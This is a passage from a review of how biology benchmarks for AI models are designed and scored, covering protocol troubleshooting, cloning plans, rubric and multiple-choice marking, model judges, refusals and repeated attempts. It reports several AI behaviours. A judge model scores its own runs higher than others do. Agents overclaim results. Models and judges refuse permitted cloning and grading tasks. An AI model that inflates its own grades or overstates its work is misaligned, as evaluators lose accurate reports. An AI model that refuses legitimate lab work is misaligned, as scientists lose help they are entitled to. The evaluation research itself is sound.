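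The model recognised a missing step about as often as a wrong value, but it was much worse at restoring the step than at correcting the value. A benchmark made mostly of changed temperatures and volumes would therefore give a higher score than one made of deleted steps. The low score for vague instructions is harder to interpret, because the altered protocol may no longer contain the information needed to recover the original amount. The best response would then be to ask the user, but scoring against the reference correction may not give credit for that.

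### Ordering, writing and hands-on experience

BioProBench is a large benchmark with a wider range of tasks. According to Li and colleagues and Sivakumar and colleagues, these include recognising and correcting errors, putting steps in order and writing protocols. The ordering task tests whether a model understands what each step depends on. In a PCR, the primers must be in the tube before the heating cycles start, but it makes little difference whether the water or the buffer goes in first. A marking rule that accepts only the original order would therefore penalise some correct answers. Protocol writing has the same problem on a larger scale. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioPRM* that a protocol can differ from the reference and still be valid.

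A correct protocol can also fail because of how someone carries it out. The enzyme for a PCR, for example, usually comes in a thick liquid that sinks to the bottom of the tube. Someone who does not mix it in may see no band on the gel, even if every temperature in the protocol is right. Experienced biologists know many such details that protocols leave out, which researchers call tacit knowledge.

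OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test reasoning about laboratory protocols. Scientists with PhDs wrote down protocols they had used themselves, and they had to substantially change at least several steps of any protocol that came from a publication. None of the procedures is available online. The scientists then wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols. Each question introduces a subtle or realistic mistake, such as poor technique when breaking up a sample, and describes the failed result.

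Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and a score of 36.4% was enough to reach the 80th percentile. In August 2025, OpenAI found that every model it tested scored below 36.4%. The scientists may have scored low because the questions require experience with particular procedures that most biologists have never used, or because several causes fit the described result and the key accepts only the one the question writer had in mind. A model that falls short may likewise lack hands-on knowledge or may have given another reasonable diagnosis.

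OpenAI uses the open-answer ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench mainly to judge whether a model could give dangerous help with biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) still includes both, but it also introduces Labwork Bench, which measures the model's intended benefits. Labwork Bench questions are based on proprietary data and ask how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the outcome, for purposes such as repairing or improving a protocol.

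### Complete cloning plans

Finding one mistake in an existing protocol takes fewer decisions than writing a protocol that works. Each cloning question in the original LAB-Bench covered only a narrow part of a scenario, and models have since exceeded the human score on them. Laurent and colleagues therefore require the whole plan in CloningQA. The model must choose or design every piece of DNA and every enzyme, and write all the steps in a simple formal language that a verifier function can run.

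The CloningQA tasks cover three common methods. In restriction cloning, one enzyme cuts the DNA at particular short sequences and another joins the pieces. Gibson assembly joins pieces whose ends overlap. Golden Gate assembly uses enzymes that cut just beside the sequence they recognise, so several pieces can join in a set order in one tube. CloningQA has only 14 tasks, so a single task moves the score by seven percentage points.

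*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 65 tasks. The project comes from DNAForge and its partner Benchling, whose software many laboratories use to record their experiments. Fifty tasks come from laboratory notebooks and give the agent a scientist's request for a particular plasmid, up to eight starting plasmids, and notes on the materials. The agent writes a plan using any of 42 laboratory operations, and a simulator runs it. The agent may take any route, but the plan passes only if it ends with one isolated product that has exactly the right sequence. The other 15 tasks come from published studies and give only a scientific aim, so the agent must also decide which plasmids the experiment needs.

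The best of eight systems, GPT-6 Astra, passed 30.6% of the time overall and 27.0% on the notebook tasks. The other seven scored between 8.6% and 22.2% overall. Astra solved 36 of the 50 notebook tasks at least once in ten attempts, so it could often produce a working plan, but not reliably.

Astra failed 365 of its 500 attempts at the notebook tasks. The simulator stopped 246 of these because of the primers, and only 5 because the product had the wrong sequence. Often each primer suited its target, but the two could not be used together because they stuck to each other or needed very different annealing temperatures. If one primer comes off its target at 52 °C and the other at 68 °C, no single annealing temperature suits both. A test that checked each primer separately would miss these problems. The simulator reports only the first error that blocks a plan, so these counts are not a complete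 diagnosis. Some primer pairs that the simulator rejects may also work in a real PCR.

The tasks that start from a scientific aim revealed another weakness. One required a small set of plasmids to show how ribosomes, which read genetic instructions to make proteins, continue past a stop signal. Of 39 submitted sets, 38 contained correct versions of four of the five plasmids required. None contained the fifth, a control that would show whether the ribosomes had really read through the signal or had started again after it. Several agents mentioned that the ribosomes might have started again but did not include a way to test this.

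### Changes that scientists really made

BenchBench-Protocol, also from Benchling, takes its problems from changes scientists made to protocols during real experiments. Sivakumar and colleagues compared published protocols with the versions scientists adapted on Benchling's platform. For each meaningful difference, they drafted a question, phrased as a scientist might ask it, and a rubric based on the change and its consequences for later steps. This produced 149 tasks from 96 published protocols.

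In a PCR task of this kind, the published protocol would contain no error. Suppose a scientist wants to copy a longer stretch of a different gene, with new primers and another enzyme. The scientist's version of the protocol has a higher annealing temperature, a longer copying step and a trial run at several temperatures. The model would get the published protocol and a question such as "I'm switching to this gene and this enzyme. What should I change?" A rubric might give credit for recalculating the annealing temperature from the new primers, following the new enzyme's requirements, allowing more time to copy the longer stretch, and trying a few temperatures before using up a scarce sample. A model that just recommended a higher annealing temperature would get only part of the credit.

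At least two scientists, each with a relevant PhD and at least three years' experience, reviewed each task. The team kept only tasks that reviewers rated "Very Strong" or "Excellent" for relevance, scientific soundness, accuracy of the rubric and overall quality. The tasks are spread unevenly across nine areas of laboratory biology. Protein work has 32 tasks, for example, while work with living organisms and animal tissue has 2 and chemical synthesis has 1.

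The team also labelled each task with its main purpose. The largest groups are checking a plan for mistakes or omissions (38 tasks), interpreting results (35), troubleshooting (29) and deciding what to record (23). Adapting a procedure is the main purpose of only 14 tasks, although every task began with an adaptation. The total score therefore broadly measures reasoning about protocols, and is relatively weak evidence of how well a model adapts them.

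Nine models answered each question ten times, with web search and their highest reasoning settings. A model's score is the average share of the weighted rubric points it earned, so 59.2% does not mean it solved 59.2% of the tasks. The last column averages only the best of the ten answers to each question.

| Model | Average score | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
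| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% |

Claude Opus 5 leads clearly in both columns, but the order of the models behind it changes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 are statistically indistinguishable on a single attempt, but Kimi K3 is about five points ahead on the best of ten. Its answers vary more in quality, and the best-of-ten score counts only the best one. GLM 5.2 rises from eighth place to fifth, partly because 12.1% of its answers were in an unusable format and scored zero, which lowers its single-attempt average. Counting only the usable answers, that average would be about 42%.

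The best-of-ten figures are an upper bound on what a user would get, because a scientist would have to pick the best of ten answers every time without the rubric used to identify it. A scientist who can easily do that probably needs the model less. The average is a better guide for a scientist who will read only one answer.

Sivakumar and colleagues also found that models did comparatively well when they had to reason from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse when a task depended on tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal gives examples of answers that sound sensible but don't account for how experiments behave. Some models took an instrument's reading as the result without considering calibration. Others treated a sample as pure despite visible signs of impurity, or overlooked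 small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

The evidence that models lack tacit knowledge is suggestive but not conclusive. The analysis of failures was informal, and no human experts took the test. Each rubric was also based on one scientist's choice, and another competent scientist might have changed the protocol differently. Expert review should have removed the most idiosyncratic choices, but reviewers who judged a rubric accurate might still have given a different answer themselves. Testing human experts would help to distinguish missing knowledge from reasonable disagreement.

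Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They selected difficult tasks, so the scores may not reflect how well models handle the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. Models had to answer in one message and could not ask which reagents or instruments were available. Closed models used their own companies' search tools, while open models used a different one. GPT-5.6 Terra marked all the answers, including its own. When Claude Opus 5 re-marked the answers to 20 of the tasks, average scores rose by 5.7 percentage points, although the order of the models changed little. The test also does not measure whether a model's advice improves the experiment, which would take a laboratory trial.

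### Does a planted error resemble a real failure?

Benchmark builders who plant errors know the cause of each one, can make thousands of items, and can compare one kind of error with another. But planted errors may look different from the mistakes people make. To test this, Li and colleagues collected 259 natural errors from protocols written by teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the kind of error in 43.6% of the natural cases and 50.8% of the planted ones. Its repair scores were 39.5 on natural errors and 35.9 on planted ones. On this evidence, planted errors are somewhat easier to classify but no easier to repair.

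The way the team chose the natural errors limits the comparison. Experts kept only protocols with one identifiable main defect and a correction they could defend. This excluded cases with several interacting faults or no clear explanation, which are the least like planted errors. The mix of error types may also differ between the natural and planted sets.

Another difference is that a troubleshooting question usually reveals that something is wrong. Shao and colleagues instead gave models 2,649 short protocols, about half of them correct, and asked them to find any errors. GPT-6-luna flagged 75% of the faulty protocols but also 43% of the correct ones. If 10 of 100 protocols contained an error, a model with these rates would flag about 8 of the faulty ones and about 39 of the correct ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. Qwen3.8-flash-next flagged 51% of the faulty protocols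 and 10% of the correct ones. A test in which every protocol has an error cannot show this trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. The measured false-alarm rates may be somewhat too high, because many of the protocols labelled correct had no further expert review and some may contain real mistakes.

The most important difference, noted earlier, is that a real failure may have a cause outside the written protocol. If a PCR gives no band, a sensible biologist would often run a control reaction with DNA and primers known to work. If the control fails too, the most likely cause is the enzyme or the machine. If it works, the biologist would next check the new primers, the sample and the temperature.

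The problem is even harder when there are several causes. Suppose the temperature is wrong and the sample has also degraded. If the scientist corrects only the temperature, there will still be no band, and they may wrongly conclude that the temperature was never a problem. A planted-error question avoids this because a single correction is supposed to restore the experiment.

The troubleshooting tasks in BenchBench-Protocol come closer to this situation. The model is given a failed or odd result and must suggest probable causes, along with a correction or a further test that would distinguish between them. There are only 29 of these tasks, and Sivakumar and colleagues leave debugging real experimental failures to future work. A model can earn credit for suggesting the control reaction, but it never receives the result, so the score does not show whether it would revise its diagnosis correctly.

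## How are answers scored, and how much does the method change the result?

The question format and marking rule can change a model's biology score by tens of percentage points, and they sometimes change which model ranks first. For example, a model asked about a failed PCR might suggest a control reaction and a check on the sample, but not mention the annealing temperature. If the reference answer is "lower the annealing temperature", the model scores zero under a strict marking rule, but it might earn more than half the points under a rubric that gives partial credit. In a multiple-choice test, the right fix would be among the options, and the model might well pick it.

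### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice marking is exact and cheap, but lucky guesses count as knowledge. If each question has k options, blind guessing gets a share 1/k right on average. Evaluators can correct a measured accuracy p with the formula

(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which puts blind guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. An accuracy of 60% on four-option questions becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 47%.

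The correction assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or picks at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and then guesses, scores 50%. The correction lowers this to 33%, although the model could not identify the correct answer to any question.

Models can also use the options to reach the correct answer after a wrong calculation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares multiple-choice problems with versions that hide the options and require the model to write a program whose result is within 5% of the correct value. On problems where a model's program was far off, the model often calculated the same wrong value in its multiple-choice response and then picked the nearest option. Correcting scores for guessing does not remove the credit models gain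 this way.

Some tests let the model decline. Every LAB-Bench question includes the option "Insufficient information to answer the question", so an evaluator can report three figures. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, precision is the share of those answers that are right, and accuracy is the share of all questions that it gets right:

accuracy = coverage × precision

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right has a coverage of 60%, a precision of 80% and an accuracy of 48%. If it guessed on the other 40 questions and got a quarter of them right, its accuracy would rise to 58% but its precision would fall to 58%. An evaluator who reports only accuracy therefore rewards guessing, which is undesirable in a model used for laboratory work.

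The instructions also affect how often a model declines to answer. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a system that supplies other models with evidence from the life sciences. In an early version, the answering model had to rely on that evidence alone, and it declined whenever the search returned off-topic results. Coverage fell and accuracy did not improve.

### The same questions without the options

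The most direct comparison of scoring methods for biology is in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which tested an agent on BixBench, the set of questions about finished bioinformatics analyses. The agent analysed the data and wrote a free answer. For the multiple-choice scores, a second model matched that answer to the closest option without seeing the analysis. The agent scored 48.8% on free answers, 55.1% on multiple choice with an option to decline, and 64.4% on multiple choice without that option.

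The options did not affect the analysis, so the 15.6-point gain comes almost entirely from the format. Guessing could explain most of it, since random guesses among four options on the 51.2% of questions that the agent got wrong would add about 13 points. Removing the option to decline had a similar effect in the original BixBench results, raising GPT-4o's score from 21% to 33% and an early Claude model's from 25% to 40%.

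Outside biology research, the difference can be larger. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models medical exam questions, first with the answer options and then without them. A separate model judged whether each free answer matched the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Correcting for guesses among four options lowers the higher figure only to about 76%, so most of the drop has other causes. Models may recognise an answer that they cannot produce. Some questions may also have several defensible answers when no options are given. The two models that specialise in medicine lost the most accuracy, so a change of format can also change how models rank.

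The gap between the two formats was about 16 points for one agent on BixBench and 31 points on average for the medical questions. It depends on how tempting the wrong options are, so these results don't provide a fixed rule for converting scores from one format to the other.

### Exact answers and programs that check them

When a question has no answer options, the simplest way to score it is to compare the answer with a key. Agents then need detailed instructions about what counts as a match. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of long bioinformatics studies, tells agents that capital letters do not matter but that spelling, punctuation and qualifiers must match the listed choice. When the answer is a list, the agent must include every correct entry and no unsupported ones.

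An all-or-nothing rule is harsh for long lists. A common alternative is the F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of the agent's entries that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct entries that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the answer key lists 100 genes and the agent returns 80, of which 60 are on the list. Exact matching gives a score of zero, whereas precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on biological images, describes a benchmark of published studies that scores lists this way. That benchmark's builders set the pass mark by asking experts to rate results, so the mark reflects what a scientist would accept.

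Answers that are single numbers need a tolerance, and Li and Ho simulate their data partly so that sound analyses give answers within it. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* adds that scoring against a fixed target avoids the advantage a rubric can give to wordy answers.

A verifier function accepts any answer that works, but it can still fail a scientifically sound answer because of errors in its records. In the 15 BenchBench-Cloning tasks that start from a scientific aim, Sivakumar and colleagues found failed submissions with correct DNA sequences but muddled records, such as one identifier for two different sequences. They reviewed 48 of the 600 attempts made at the highest settings and reversed 27 failures. After the remaining marking, 22 of these counted as passes, about one in eight of all the passes on these tasks.

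A verifier can also enforce the wording of a request very strictly. One task asked for the smallest set of plasmids that would answer a question. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol built eight and failed every attempt, while most other systems submitted four and passed. The rule is reasonable because making extra plasmids takes a laboratory time and money. But a reader who saw only the scores of zero might think the two models had misunderstood the biology.

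### Weighted rubrics

A rubric gives partial credit. If criterion i is worth wᵢ points, and xᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the normalised score for a task with m criteria is

S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

A rubric for the failed PCR might give 4 points for correcting the annealing temperature, 3 for a control reaction, 2 for checking the sample and 1 for explaining what each result would mean. The model that suggested the control and the check, and explained both, would score (3 + 2 + 1) / 10 = 0.6.

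An evaluator can average these scores or count how many reach a pass mark, and the two methods can rank models differently. Suppose the pass mark is 0.7. A model that scores 0.6 on every task has a mean of 0.6 but passes none of them. A model that scores 1.0 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the rest has a lower mean, 0.55, but passes half of them.

Liu and colleagues report both figures for LifeSciBench, with a pass mark of 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, scored highest.

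| Model | Mean normalised score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the size of the lead differs. GPT-Rosalind's mean is 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, and its pass rate is 40% higher. A developer advertising progress and a sceptic could therefore each cite the measure that suits their case.

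Much of the difference between the columns comes from answers that were partly right. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. It might have found the right evidence but missed a constraint or left a calculation unfinished. A scientist who plans to rework such an answer may still find it useful, so the mean is informative for them, but the pass rate is a better guide for someone who needs a complete answer.

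The pass mark is partly arbitrary. In the tumour task described earlier, an answer that did only what was requested would lose 15 of the 76 points on criteria that went beyond the request. It would score 80% and pass, but would fail if it lost more than seven further points. It would also fail if the pass mark were 85%.

Both totals also hide large differences between types of task. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or web links. Its mean score was 0.718 for scientific communication, a small category, and 0.712 for connecting laboratory evidence to patients. Exact sequences and chemical structures were among the weakest areas for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, third overall, had the highest score of the five models on 214 of the 750 tasks. On 171 of the 750, no model passed even once.

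### Language models as judges

When there are thousands of answers, another language model usually decides whether each one meets each criterion. Brueckner and colleagues studied how much the choice of judge matters on K-Bench, where nine models each attempted 178 real requests, giving 1,602 runs. Three judges scored every run from 0 to 10 without knowing which model had produced it. They read the answer and a log of the agent's actions, and opened the files the agent had made. A score of 8 meant that "a domain scientist would accept this work with minor edits".

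The judges agreed closely on the order of the nine models but much less on how good the work was. Kendall's W for the order, which is 1 when all judges give the same ranking and 0 when their rankings show no agreement, was 0.955.

| Judge | Mean for all runs | Mean for GPT-5.6 Sol | Mean for Claude Opus 5 | Models at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.37 | 7.90 | 6.40 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | 8.01 | 8.15 | 2 |
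| Qwen3.8-max | 6.38 | 8.20 | 8.29 | 2 |

When the three judges' scores are averaged, exactly one model reaches 8. The number of models rated as able to do acceptable work therefore ranges from none to two, depending on the judge. The strictest judge called 22.2% of runs fully successful, and the most lenient called 48.9% successful. Without scores from human scientists, nobody knows which judge is closest to an expert's standard. Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores with experts' scores on a sample of LifeSciBench answers, and a similar check could settle the question here.

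The high agreement on order also needs careful interpretation, because the nine models differ greatly in quality and any sensible judge would put the weakest near the bottom. First place is much less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and one of the models being judged, and it was the only judge that ranked itself first.

Brueckner and colleagues measured this self-preference as the gap between a judge's scores for its own runs and its scores for everyone else's, minus the same gap in the other two judges' scores. The subtraction removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and the real quality of its runs. The result was +0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +0.11 for Grok 4.5, another judge that was also tested. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points in the pooled scores, but without its own marks it would have come second by about 0.1 points.

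The judges also labelled faults, most often overclaiming, which means reporting more than the work supports. They flagged it in 31.4% of the 4,806 assessments. Counting runs that at least one judge flagged gives a rate of 54.4%, while counting only those that all three flagged gives 12.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 6.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The judges disagreed on scores too, most of all for scientific accuracy, which matters most to a scientist. Their scores differed by an average of 1.47 points on accuracy and 0.59 on communication.

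A language model can also judge an answer after a program has checked it. On ten of the BenchBench-Cloning tasks, Sivakumar and colleagues multiplied the program's result by a rubric score from GPT-6 Astra, and an attempt needed a final score of at least 0.9 to pass. Of 142 attempts that passed the program's check, 34 scored below 0.9, most often because the plan did not show clearly how to get from the supplied materials to the product.

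GPT-6 Astra was both a grader and one of the models tested. As grader, it failed 2 of its own 28 attempts that had reached this stage and 32 of the 114 from other models. This does not prove that it favoured its own work, because its plans may have been more complete. Claude Mythos 5.1 regraded the design tasks and agreed with the reported outcome in 89.7% of the cases it graded, or 0.76 after correction for chance agreement.

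### Scoring the steps

All these methods can give full marks for a correct result that an agent reached by luck or from memory. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) argues for marking the trace, the record of what the agent did. Phylo is a company that develops an agent called Biomni Lab. Phylo's benchmark, BiomniBench, marks how the agent handled the data, which methods it chose, whether it used statistics correctly, how reliable its sources were, and whether its reasoning was coherent.

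For an analysis of which patients survive longest, the rubric might give credit for merging the files by the correct identifiers, keeping one row per patient, choosing a standard survival test, correcting for the number of tests, and not claiming that a gene causes survival when the data show only an association. An agent that did all this but set one threshold differently could get a different final number. It would then get no credit under exact matching but lose very little under the rubric.

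On an early set of 15 tasks, Biomni Lab scored 65.0, compared with 68.5 for senior scientists from large drug companies and 48.5 for junior scientists. Three other agents scored between 47.8 and 52.7. The sample is very small, and the company that designed the test also built Biomni Lab. The later paper, *BiomniBench*, describes 100 tasks that the benchmark's builders developed with original authors or other experts. It reports that agents reliably cite real sources but are weaker at choosing methods and interpreting the biology. A single mark for the final answer would not show this difference.

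A run can score well on its steps and still reach a wrong final answer. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* compares step scores with final answers on analyses of individual cells. Runs with a correct final answer earned an average of 75.9% of the step points, and runs with a wrong one earned 58.7%. Many of the runs in the top tenth by step score ended in a wrong answer. LatchBio therefore reports results from the final answers and uses the step scores to diagnose what went wrong. *BIABench* also scores the process separately, so tidy work cannot make up for a wrong conclusion.

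### Refusals and unfinished work

Evaluators also have to decide how to score attempts that produce no answer. Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of its 500 attempts at the notebook tasks in BenchBench-Cloning. Sivakumar and colleagues counted these as failures, so its 76 passes gave it a score of 15.2%, fifth of eight systems. Excluding the refusals would raise its score to 19.2% (76 of 396) and move it to second place, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

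Both figures are valid. The lower one describes what a biologist would get from the product, and the higher one is closer to what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. An evaluator worried about misuse needs something like the higher figure, because a refusal can hide a dangerous ability. The higher figure is still an estimate, since the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

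In June 2026, Inspect Evals published a new run of GPT-5.2 on LABBench2, the benchmark by Laurent and colleagues. The model solved 4 of the 14 cloning tasks (28.6%), but it declined about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds, so it solved roughly half of those it attempted.

Judges sometimes refuse too. In the same run, the judge declined to grade 9 of the 168 answers about scientific papers, so the published accuracy of 79.9% covers only the other 159. Counting the nine as wrong would lower it to 75.6%. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to grade 63 of 450 attempts when it checked the BenchBench-Cloning results.

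The treatment of unfinished runs can also change the result. In K-Bench, 258 runs ended before the agent had finished, and they averaged 2.18 out of 10. Two of the weaker models failed to finish more than half their runs. If Brueckner and colleagues had discarded these runs as technical faults, the weakest models' scores would have risen the most.

### Harness, tools and repeated attempts

*BiomniBench* ran its models in four agent harnesses and found that changing the harness affected scores more than moving from one model generation to the next. K-Bench ran all nine models in the same harness, which makes differences in score easier to attribute to the models. BenchBench-Cloning used each developer's own agent software where it existed. Its scores are closer to what a customer would experience, but a high score may be partly due to the software.

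How a model receives a DNA sequence can also affect its score. In LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues supplied sequences in the prompt or in a file, or left the model to find them. Models did very poorly when they had to find the sequence. With tools, two models did better on cloning tasks when the long sequences came in files. GPT-5.2 Pro could not accept the necessary file types through its programming interface, so its low score with files reflects that limit much more than its ability in biology.

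Scores can also vary with the amount of computation a model uses. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 7.2% of its attempts at the BenchBench-Cloning notebook tasks at low effort and 19.0% at the highest effort, which cost about 16 times as much per attempt.

Repeated attempts can change a score even more. Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every task were equally hard and a model passed each attempt with probability p, then

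pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of single attempts at the notebook tasks. From that rate, the formula predicts a pass@10 of about 96%, but the measured figure was 72% because the tasks are not equally hard and the model failed some of them every time. It solved only 2 of the 50 tasks on every one of the ten attempts. The same runs therefore give a score of 72% if one success in ten is enough, 27% if the attempts are averaged, or 4% if the model has to succeed every time.

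The scoring method can also change the ranking. On BenchBench-Protocol, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.1 Sol on single attempts, by 19.0% to 16.4%, but lost on the best of ten attempts, by 58% to 66%, because its successes were concentrated on fewer tasks. *OmicsBench* can let an agent try again after a hint that its answer fell short. A score after such a hint reflects information that a scientist with an unsolved problem would not have.

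### Which scores can readers compare?

Two models' scores are comparable when the items, harness, marking rule, number of attempts and treatment of refusals are all the same. Different evaluators can then get similar results. The Inspect Evals run covered six LABBench2 families with settings close to the original ones, and its scores differed from the published ones by at most 3.9 percentage points. Every difference was within one standard error, the typical size of a chance error.

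Comparisons between versions of a benchmark are much weaker evidence of the scoring method's effect. Laurent and colleagues found that accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench for the same kinds of work. But they had also removed the answer options, written new questions and often made the model find its own sources, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the drop.

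Rubric scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, even when the numbers are close. Claude Opus 5's 59.2% on BenchBench-Protocol and GPT-Rosalind's 0.576 on LifeSciBench are both average shares of rubric points, but different experts chose each benchmark's tasks and decided what earned credit.

Scores from model judges are safest for ranking systems that the same judges marked, provided that the gap in scores is large and no judge marks itself or a closely related model. They are a poor basis for claims that a system meets an absolute standard, or for claims about progress over time if the judge has changed. Replacing K-Bench's strictest judge with its most lenient one would raise the average score by one point, even if the tested models stayed the same.

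## How well do current models do, and what do developers use the scores for?

As of late 2026, the best models can answer most questions from the text of a single paper, patent or trial record. They also solve most short data puzzles that a human expert can solve. They reproduce about half the results of a complete computational study, and in June 2026 the best score on the long problems in GeneBench-Pro was below a third. Developers cite scores like these to show that a model is useful to scientists. They use other scores, mostly on virology and laboratory troubleshooting, to judge whether a model needs stronger safeguards against misuse.

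### Finding and reading information

Laurent and colleagues keep a leaderboard for LABBench2 that gives a score for each task family. It was last updated on 23 March 2026, according to Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page, so newer models may well do better. The table lists the best score in each family, with or without tools.

| Task family | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, shown as an image | 95.0% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
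| Clinical trials | 93.3% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Patents | 90.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Reasons for excluding a study | 90.0% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Tables, inside the whole paper | 88.0% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Text of papers | 85.1% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Tables, paper not supplied | 70.0% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Figures, shown as an image | 66.3% | GPT-5.2 |
| Figures, inside the whole paper | 64.4% | GPT-5.2 |
| Protocol errors | 61.6% | Gemini 3 Pro |
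| Databases | 45.3% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Sequences | 44.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Figures, paper not supplied | 42.6% | GPT-5.2 |
| Supplementary files | 36.8% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Cloning plans | 35.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The top four families are close to saturation, where a benchmark no longer separates the best models. Models do well on the questions about papers, patents and trials, which require finding a document and reading its text, so they can usually do both. They do much worse when the answer is in a figure they must find, a supplementary file or a database record. Laurent and colleagues suggest that supplementary files are hard because they come in many formats, including spreadsheets and PDFs. Databases have their own identifiers and many entries with similar names, so a model can reach the right website and still open the wrong record.

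With web search and code execution, the five models' average scores across the families were 15 to 26 percentage points higher. GPT-5.2 gained the most, going from 34.5% to 60.9% and from fourth place to first. The runs with tools also used a "high" setting, presumably for reasoning effort, so the tools may not account for the whole gain. These runs covered only 14 of the 15 rows above, but even if the models had scored zero on the missing row, the four that completed all 15 without tools would each have gained at least 12 points.

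These averages give every row equal weight, so the 14 cloning tasks count as much as the 400 sequence questions.

### Analysing data

The next table shows newer models' results on benchmarks of data analysis and protocols, with the highest score in each source. The scores for Claude models come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026).

| Benchmark and part | Model | Score | Date | Tools |
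|---|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench3, all 20 studies | Gemini 4 Argon | 52.3% | October 2026 | Code, screened web access |
| GeneBench-Pro, all 129 problems | GPT-5.6 Sol, Pro mode | 31.5% | June 2026 | Code |
| BioMysteryBench, questions that people solved | Claude Opus 5 | 91.4% | September 2026 | Code, a few websites |
| BioMysteryBench, questions that nobody solved | Claude Opus 5 | 51.8% | September 2026 | Code, a few websites |
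| SpatialBench Verified, 115 problems | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 77.6% | September 2026 | Code |
| SingleCellBench, 195 problems | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.9% | September 2026 | Code |
| Protocol troubleshooting | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 70.2% | September 2026 | Code, web search |
| Extending a published protocol | Claude Opus 5 | 80.0% | September 2026 | Code, web search |

LatchBio's SpatialBench Verified and SingleCellBench test how well models analyse gene activity, the first in tissue slices and the second in single cells. Anthropic ran these private benchmarks only on its own models, so a model from another company might score higher.

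BioMysteryBench is close to saturation on the questions that human experts solved. The six models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 83.6% and 91.4% on those questions, but between 28.8% and 51.8% on the rest. The harder questions therefore separate the models much better, which an overall score doesn't show. On 5 November, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* leaderboard had Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 81.1%, GPT-6.1 Sol at 79.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.3%. The cost per test differed far more, at $2.95 for Sonnet 5.5 and $0.37 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

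A model's score on BixBench3 is the average share of a study's result files that it reproduces. The ten best models on Koch and colleagues' leaderboard score between 46.0% and 52.3%. Each model was run only once, so the order within this group means little. Claude Opus 5 scored 40.6%, below the older Claude Opus 4.8 at 46.0%. GPT-6 Sol scored 47.0% and cost an average of $13 per study, compared with $59 for Gemini 4 Argon.

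In August, Koch and colleagues examined where 13 models failed. The models reproduced 30% of the files that come directly from raw data and 24% of those that need at least three stages of analysis, so most of the difficulty arises at the start. Weak runs often ended early or repeated the same failing step. An average attempt took 6.8 hours, long enough for a software setup fault to matter as much as a mistake in the biology.

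GeneBench-Pro is harder because the model also has to choose the method. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer than 10% of the problems at its lowest reasoning level, 28.7% at its highest, and 31.5% with Pro mode. One of the benchmark's expert reviewers thought most agents failed because they weren't cautious enough about faults in the data, such as samples with the wrong ancestry label. OpenAI thought models might saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026.

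### What "above expert level" means

Whether a model is "above expert level" depends on who took the test for the human baseline, which of their scores the evaluator uses, and how much time and help they had.

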